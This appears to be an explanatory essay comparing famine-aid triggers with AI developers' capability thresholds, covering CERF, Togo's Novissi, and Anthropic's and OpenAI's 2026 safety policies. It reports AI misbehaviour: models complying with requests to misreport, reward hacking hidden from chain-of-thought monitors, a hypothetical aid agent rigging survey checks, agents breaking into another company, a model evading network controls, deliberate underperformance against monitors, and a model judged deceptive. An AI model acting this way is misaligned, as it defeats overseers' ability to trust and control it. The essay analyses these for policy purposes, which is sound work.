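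*The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) objected that donors already had early warnings and that responses to food crises were chronically underfunded. The Somali famine of 2011 supports this objection.

By 2020 the World Bank was describing the project more modestly. Its *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)* says the partnership had "explored the use of statistical models" and calls this work preliminary. The partnership had also informed CERF's pilots and a new source of World Bank finance for slow-onset crises. According to ReliefWeb, Somalia was due to be one of the first countries to use the mechanism. The Bank supported the design of Somalia's CERF framework, but that framework used analysts' projections, and there is no sign that an Artemis forecast ever triggered the release of money.

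The financing ideas therefore outlasted the AI, but even with them it was unclear when to act. Lentz and Maxwell's *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?* (2022) describes Somalia in early December 2021, when rains had failed, fighting was intense, and forecasters expected another poor season. Decision-makers still weren't sure whether it was time for anticipatory action. Only about $40 million had gone to such action that year, or 4 per cent of the $1 billion response plan.

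The World Bank now helps governments write national plans for food crises. According to its *Countries catalyze new preparedness plans*, each plan defines what counts as a major crisis in that country and sets out who does what, and when, to raise money and act early.

### Ranking people in Togo

In Togo, a learned model helped determine which individuals got money. The government launched a programme called Novissi in 2020 to send cash by mobile phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the method Novissi used when it expanded into rural areas with the charity GiveDirectly. The researchers used satellite images to identify the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas). They also surveyed phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty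 from phone records. The programme aimed to pay people who lived in those cantons and had a predicted consumption below $1.25 a day.

Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors, which occur when a method leaves out poor people it was meant to reach. The model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. These percentages are relative, so if a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, a 21 per cent reduction would still leave out about 40.

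Outsiders can't recompute a person's place in the ranking because phone records are private. Researchers can test the model only by finding out separately who is poor. The model may also go out of date as people change how they use their phones, which they might do deliberately if they learn that phone use affects payments. A more accurate ranking of phone users can't help anyone without a phone.

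Novissi is the clearest case here of a learned model allocating aid without a person deciding on each recipient. People still chose the poverty line, the budget and the cantons. But a refused applicant would find it hard to challenge the formula, as with Jordan's Takaful.

### Agents that gather their own evidence

All these systems use data that their designers chose, whereas an AI agent could choose what to look for. If a fund asked an agent to watch for drought in Malawi, the agent might read ministry bulletins, compare satellite images, message field staff and order a survey before sending money. CERES also runs without anyone intervening, but it goes through the same seven stages every week, so it isn't an agent in this sense.

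No humanitarian fund appears to have let an AI agent release money. The food-crisis systems of 2026 are far from doing so, since CERES only advises and the forecasts by Machefer and colleagues are research that includes a proposal. The history of the Famine Action Mechanism is a good reason to treat an announced system as a plan until someone documents what it did.

With a trigger, people have already chosen the response, so the forecast only has to predict hunger. An agent that chooses how to help also needs to know what causes it. Machefer and colleagues found that the level of food prices was their model's most important predictor, but they detected no effect of that level on the chance of a crisis three months later. Outbreaks of conflict were among the weakest predictors, yet they raised the chance by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the data source. The researchers call these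 estimates modest and only moderately robust. An agent that directed aid at whatever best predicted hunger could spend the money on something that makes no difference.

Backtesting an agent is difficult too. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the 2011 Somali famine, so a correct "forecast" of that famine is little evidence that the model can predict new ones. And if the agent would have telephoned a village at the time, nobody knows what the villagers would have told it.

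| | Threshold on a measured index | Threshold on a learned forecast | Learned ranking of people | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented example | Somali Red Crescent's drought trigger | Food-crisis models of Machefer and colleagues (research only) | Novissi | None known that releases aid |
| Can an outsider recompute the answer? | Yes, with the same data | Yes, if the code, data and model version are public | Rarely, because personal records are private | Only in part, because a second run may take different steps |
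| Can designers backtest it? | Yes | Yes, on periods after the training data | Yes, against a survey of who is poor | Poorly |
| Does retraining change the answer? | There is no retraining, but people can redesign it | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so can new instructions or tools |
| Can it influence what it measures? | Only through the aid it releases | Through that aid, and through analysts who read the forecast | Through that aid, and as people adapt to the ranking | Also directly, if it can order surveys or edit records |
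| Has this kind released money without a person deciding on the case? | Yes, through CERF | Possibly for storms, but no known case for food crises | Yes | No known case |

### What people ask machines to do

To write a trigger, people have to state exactly what should happen, but they could give an agent a broad goal, such as making good use of the budget. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how this difference affects honesty, using a task unrelated to aid.

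In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while claiming ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
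|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar to those in the first study. The dial's design may explain part of the drop, since only one of its seven settings asked for maximum accuracy. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls.

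In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more in the die-roll task. In a tax task, people asked machines to cheat only slightly more, telling them to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents. So dishonesty depends a good deal on how people give instructions, and delegating to a machine doesn't always increase it.

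Obedience differed much more between humans and models. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban, in the user's instructions, on the specific kind of misreporting. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

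Participants in the die-roll experiment knew the honest answer and could gain a few cents by lying, whereas aid officials can honestly disagree about which drought deserves money. Still, a ministry that wanted to spend less on an unpopular region would have to write a stricter threshold for that region into a trigger, while it could ask an agent for savings without mentioning the region. But writing a rule doesn't guarantee honesty. Participants who wrote one cheated more than those who reported their own rolls.

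### Scoring well without doing the task

A rainfall trigger compares measured rainfall with a fixed threshold. People can corrupt the rainfall record, as the Colorado ranchers could, but the trigger cannot alter the record or play any part in the tampering. Its rule also stays the same whether its decisions turn out well or badly.

Developers train many AI systems differently, by scoring their attempts at a task and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If something other than doing the task also scores well, training can reinforce that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. It is a form of Goodhart's law in which the system exploits the measure of its own performance, and it can happen without anyone intending harm.

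In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model at OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. During training on programming tasks, the model learned to pass automatic tests without writing programs that worked. A second model could often detect this by reading the reasoning, and did so better than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

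A fund might hope to supervise an AI agent by reading its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring promising but fragile, because later changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. The fund would therefore need to know how the developer had trained the agent.

The problem could arise in aid. Suppose an agent warns of a crisis in ten districts and is right about six. Its score is the share of surveyed warnings that prove right, but it can also choose where to send the survey teams. If it sends them to the five districts with the clearest signs, they may find a crisis in all five. The agent then scores 100 per cent instead of 60, though its forecasts are no better and nobody discovers the four false alarms.

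As with rain gauges, the defence is to keep the measurement out of reach of whoever benefits from it. Someone else should choose the survey districts and collect the results. A forecasting model with no tools can't order a survey, however accurate it is. The risk therefore depends on what actions a system can take, how its developers trained it, and how capable it is.

### The case for a more capable decider

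A fixed index is predictable partly because it uses very few inputs. A more capable system could have compared Malawi's drought insurance policy with the government's seed advice and pointed out the mistaken crop assumption before anyone signed. Later, it could have weighed officials' reports of ruined crops against the model's estimate. Software that can read thousands of documents could help combine information held by several organisations.

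Some learned models can already work without a previous food-security assessment. When Machefer and colleagues withheld that assessment from models that can handle missing data, performance fell by no more than 7 percentage points on any measure. A trigger that relies only on the IPC can't work where nobody has completed an assessment.

A capable system might also explain a refusal better than an index reading can. It could list any field reports it relied on and the evidence that would have changed the result. Staff could then correct a false report or a wrong assumption while there was still time to pay.

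But people can falsify or suppress the local evidence that makes such a system useful. Lentz and Maxwell combined six studies with more than 400 interviewees, and found that interested parties delay data collection, restrict access and intimidate analysts. This happens most often in famines driven by conflict, where the government overseeing the data may also be fighting in the war. Conflict was the main or a major driver in 13 of the 15 worst humanitarian crises of 2021, so local reports may be least trustworthy in some of the places with the greatest need. A satellite rainfall index is less informative there, but harder to falsify or suppress.

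### How to test that case

Researchers could test whether a system can detect bad assumptions by collecting the design documents for 50 past triggers and introducing an error, such as the wrong crop or planting date, into each of ten. If the system flagged eight of the ten altered designs and four of the 40 sound ones, two-thirds of its warnings would be right. If it flagged 20 sound designs instead of four, fewer than a third would be right, and busy staff might start ignoring it. Local agronomists should take the same test, because a fund could ask them to check designs instead.

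A system's explanations need to be tested separately, because a plausible reason may have had nothing to do with the decision. If the explanation for advising against payment is that the rains recovered in February, a tester can remove the February rain from the data and run the system again. If the advice stays the same in repeated trials, the recovery probably wasn't the deciding factor.

To show that it can forecast, the system has to make predictions before anyone knows the outcome. CERES is a useful example because Pedersen publishes every prediction permanently and announced in advance how he would grade them. He expects 2,500 to 5,000 graded predictions within 12 to 24 months. These will overlap heavily because each covers 90 days and CERES makes a new one for every country each week. Only about four separate 90-day periods fit in a year, or about 170 across 43 countries, and many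 of those countries will stay in the phase they are already in.

A fund could run a capable system alongside its trigger, without giving it any control over money, and study the seasons in which their results differed. In the invented drought district, the trigger was wrong in 14 seasons out of 100. Suppose the system would have corrected 8 of those errors and made 3 new ones. These 11 differences are weak evidence that the system is more reliable, because if the two were equally reliable, the system would still be right in at least 8 of the 11 about 11 per cent of the time. The fund would need to combine results from many districts, and to weigh missed crises more heavily than false alarms if that is its policy.

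The trial should also include some false field reports, so the fund learns how easily someone could mislead the system. The system shouldn't choose which districts the evaluators check. Reviewing a trigger's design is a safer first use of the system than releasing money, because people can check the problems it flags before the season starts.

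## What happens when AI developers set triggers for themselves?

Some AI developers have set triggers for their own work, called capability thresholds. Each is a level of AI ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a new model is, so developers use test results as a proxy, much as a relief fund uses rainfall. For example, if a model does well enough on tests of hacking skill, the developer should protect it better, delay its release or halt its development.

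Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections ready, and must wait for them if necessary. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

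At first these commitments were fairly easy to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the policy led the company to build better filters, and that the burden was reasonable. When tests left Anthropic unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. This meant accepting some false alarms, which is easier when each one adds little burden.

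### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The higher levels would have been more demanding. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined, and by 2026 it doubted that any company could meet them alone. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. RAND calls the strictest security standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

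In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its plans are now public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

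Anthropic blames "an anti-regulatory political climate", requirements that are "very hard to meet unilaterally", and a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

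Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a rival is close behind. That is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners, so a promise that lapses at that point gives little protection to the people relying on it.

In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly, before it reached the higher levels. This is more like redesigning a drought trigger between seasons than overruling one while crops are dying. Anthropic could also have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it says that would have undermined the policy's purpose. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

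### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

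On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, while other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

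OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra the company's first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what counts as having "specified" the standards. It had written new requirements for isolating, monitoring and securing Astra, and it held back work that failed them. That was enough for development to continue on a lenient reading, but on a strict one, all development should have stopped until the standards existed and OpenAI had made the promised update. OpenAI can reply that it hadn't yet concluded in early August that Astra was Critical, but in that case the halt requirement had no effect, because OpenAI already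 had safeguards it considered good enough by the time it made the designation.

No revised framework seems to have appeared before the designation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as a work in progress.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so the version "isn't much of a commitment". A drought insurance policy with the same weakness would pay out when rainfall fell below 60 per cent of normal, unless the insurer judged that farmers were coping.

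### Which pauses did a rule decide?

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times in 2026, and mostly it wasn't following a rule written beforehand.

| Decision | What prompted it | Prior rule or fresh judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial pause of work on Astra, 7 August | Tests that couldn't rule out Critical ability | A prior threshold prompted it, but OpenAI chose how much to pause |
| Two-week training pause, disclosed 18 August | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company | Fresh judgement |
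| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Fresh judgement, then newly written requirements |
| 11-day pause, September | A model in training reached the internet | Probably a rule for the affected run and judgement for the rest |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | Judgement against an unpublished standard |

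In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that scores a model's attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company wanted time to meet higher standards for security and monitoring. OpenAI's framework called for a review, not a pause, if safeguards weren't working as expected. Sam Altman, the chief executive, says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", a condition that outsiders have no way to check.

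In September a model in training used a configuration error to get around OpenAI's network controls and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A rule in place since August required staff who received a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That rule would have covered that model's training run, but there is no sign that any rule required OpenAI to stop the other training and evaluation.

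The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done, which suggests that a standard existed beforehand. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports only that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed evaluations. Jain also described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting with hard tasks, which sounds more like judgement than a fixed threshold. OpenAI treats the case as separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

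OpenAI gave up weeks of work, and then a product, though no published threshold required it to. This is evidence that a developer with discretion will sometimes choose to stop. But both of the longer training pauses came after a model had escaped its limits, much as donors funded aid to Somalia after the famine declaration.

OpenAI has since built something closer to a trigger. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that must approve a model's output before the model can produce it. A second model monitors training and can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If the service fails, all requests stay blocked until it recovers. Stopping is therefore now the default when something goes wrong during a training run, but the service doesn't decide whether OpenAI should build the next model.

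### How these triggers differ from aid triggers

| | CERF framework | Parametric insurance | Developer's capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | Mostly forecasters and agencies outside the fund | A calculation agent, which may be the insurer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who may revise the threshold? | The fund and its partners | Both parties together | The developer |
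| Can an outsider enforce it? | Probably not in court | The policyholder can | Only where a law says so |
| Who bears the cost of firing? | The fund, with donors' money | The insurer | The developer first, then its users |

African Risk Capacity calculated its own payouts for Malawi, so a conflict of interest in measurement isn't unique to AI. But the formula used satellite data and a contract that Malawi also had. OpenAI chooses its own tests, runs them and interprets the results. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

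Developers also revise their thresholds often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent changes are reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, and CERF also puts a time limit on its frameworks. But Anthropic can change its policy without a counterparty's agreement, while Malawi couldn't change the maize in its insurance policy unless the insurer agreed.

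The biggest difference is who benefits when a trigger is met. A drought policyholder has a strong incentive to insist on a payout. When a capability threshold is triggered, the developer loses time and revenue, while everyone else faces somewhat less risk but has no contract to enforce.

Suppose a halt would cost a developer $1 billion, and releasing the model carries a 1 per cent chance of $300 billion in damage, which OpenAI would class as severe. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the halt is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected loss is $300 million, and it does better to release the model.

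Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, so that one developer's halt removes only a quarter of the risk. That reduction is worth $750 million, less than the halt costs, so even a developer that cared about everyone equally would go ahead. If both halted, they would remove the whole $3 billion risk at a cost of $2 billion. This is the best argument for Anthropic's change of policy, and it resembles the problem of donors who each wait for the others to pay. But it supports binding both developers, which a voluntary policy can't do. OpenAI had planned for the same situation by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival.

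Caution can burden users as well as the developer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Astra's safeguards can also slow or stop users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### The case for flexibility

Developers have better reasons for wanting discretion than the cost of stopping. Unlike a rain gauge's reading, a model's score depends on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

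Tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures skill at exploiting known software flaws. But its training data may have contained some of the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

A model might even do badly on a test on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors catching it. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform without them. Still, the ability makes a low score less reassuring, a problem that drought indices don't have.

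A capability threshold can also measure the wrong thing. It concerns what a model can do, while the incidents of 2026 also depended on what models tended to do. OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and left off-limits targets within reach as bait. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Yet Astra was the one rated Critical, and Sol was only High. Astra also had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that halted work only on Critical models would have missed that attack and then stopped the model that behaved better in this test. (The attack did far less damage than the framework was written to prevent, and the test results are OpenAI's own.)

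OpenAI's latest proposal has a similar weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to follow shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a set level, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity and other evaluations.

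Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. If it gives the n tokens of a passage a combined probability P, then

perplexity = P^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity is better. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. One splits the sentence into four tokens, so its perplexity is 8. The other splits it into six, so its perplexity is 4. They predicted the sentence equally well, but only the second model would fall below a limit of 5.

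Developers can correct for that by measuring per character, but other problems remain. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. If developers bound themselves rigidly to this number, a model could become much more dangerous without approaching the limit.

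These are good reasons for letting developers stop before they reach a threshold, since most of them suggest that tests can understate danger. They give less support to letting developers continue after crossing one. Anthropic's biology tests give some support for continuing, because passing them did not show that its models were dangerous. But a developer that continues on those grounds is judging its own evidence, with a great deal of money at stake.

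### What outsiders can compel

Several arrangements would bring in somebody else, though most of them give that person access to information and not the power to stop anything.

In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's level of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the pledge.

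Apollo, one such evaluator, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under these terms, Apollo could expose a missed threshold but couldn't order a halt.

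OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can use it to make a company accept an auditor's findings.

State laws go further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. That penalty is small compared with the cost of a long pause. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces only the current version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. Illinois's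 SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a developer kept its commitments, but a finding that it didn't would not in itself stop a training run.

The European Union has the strongest powers of these. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the sale of a model in the EU, or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't escape these powers by rewriting its policy. But they mainly concern models on the European market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company in California is still training or testing. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation, and the September escape came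 from a training run.

A court could restrict training directly. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to comply even if it no longer thought a halt was worthwhile.

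OpenAI's December proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the shared limits or what governments would do. It came a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for laws on the pace of AI development. OpenAI says that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Shared limits would help with these problems only if each company could verify that the others were keeping to them.
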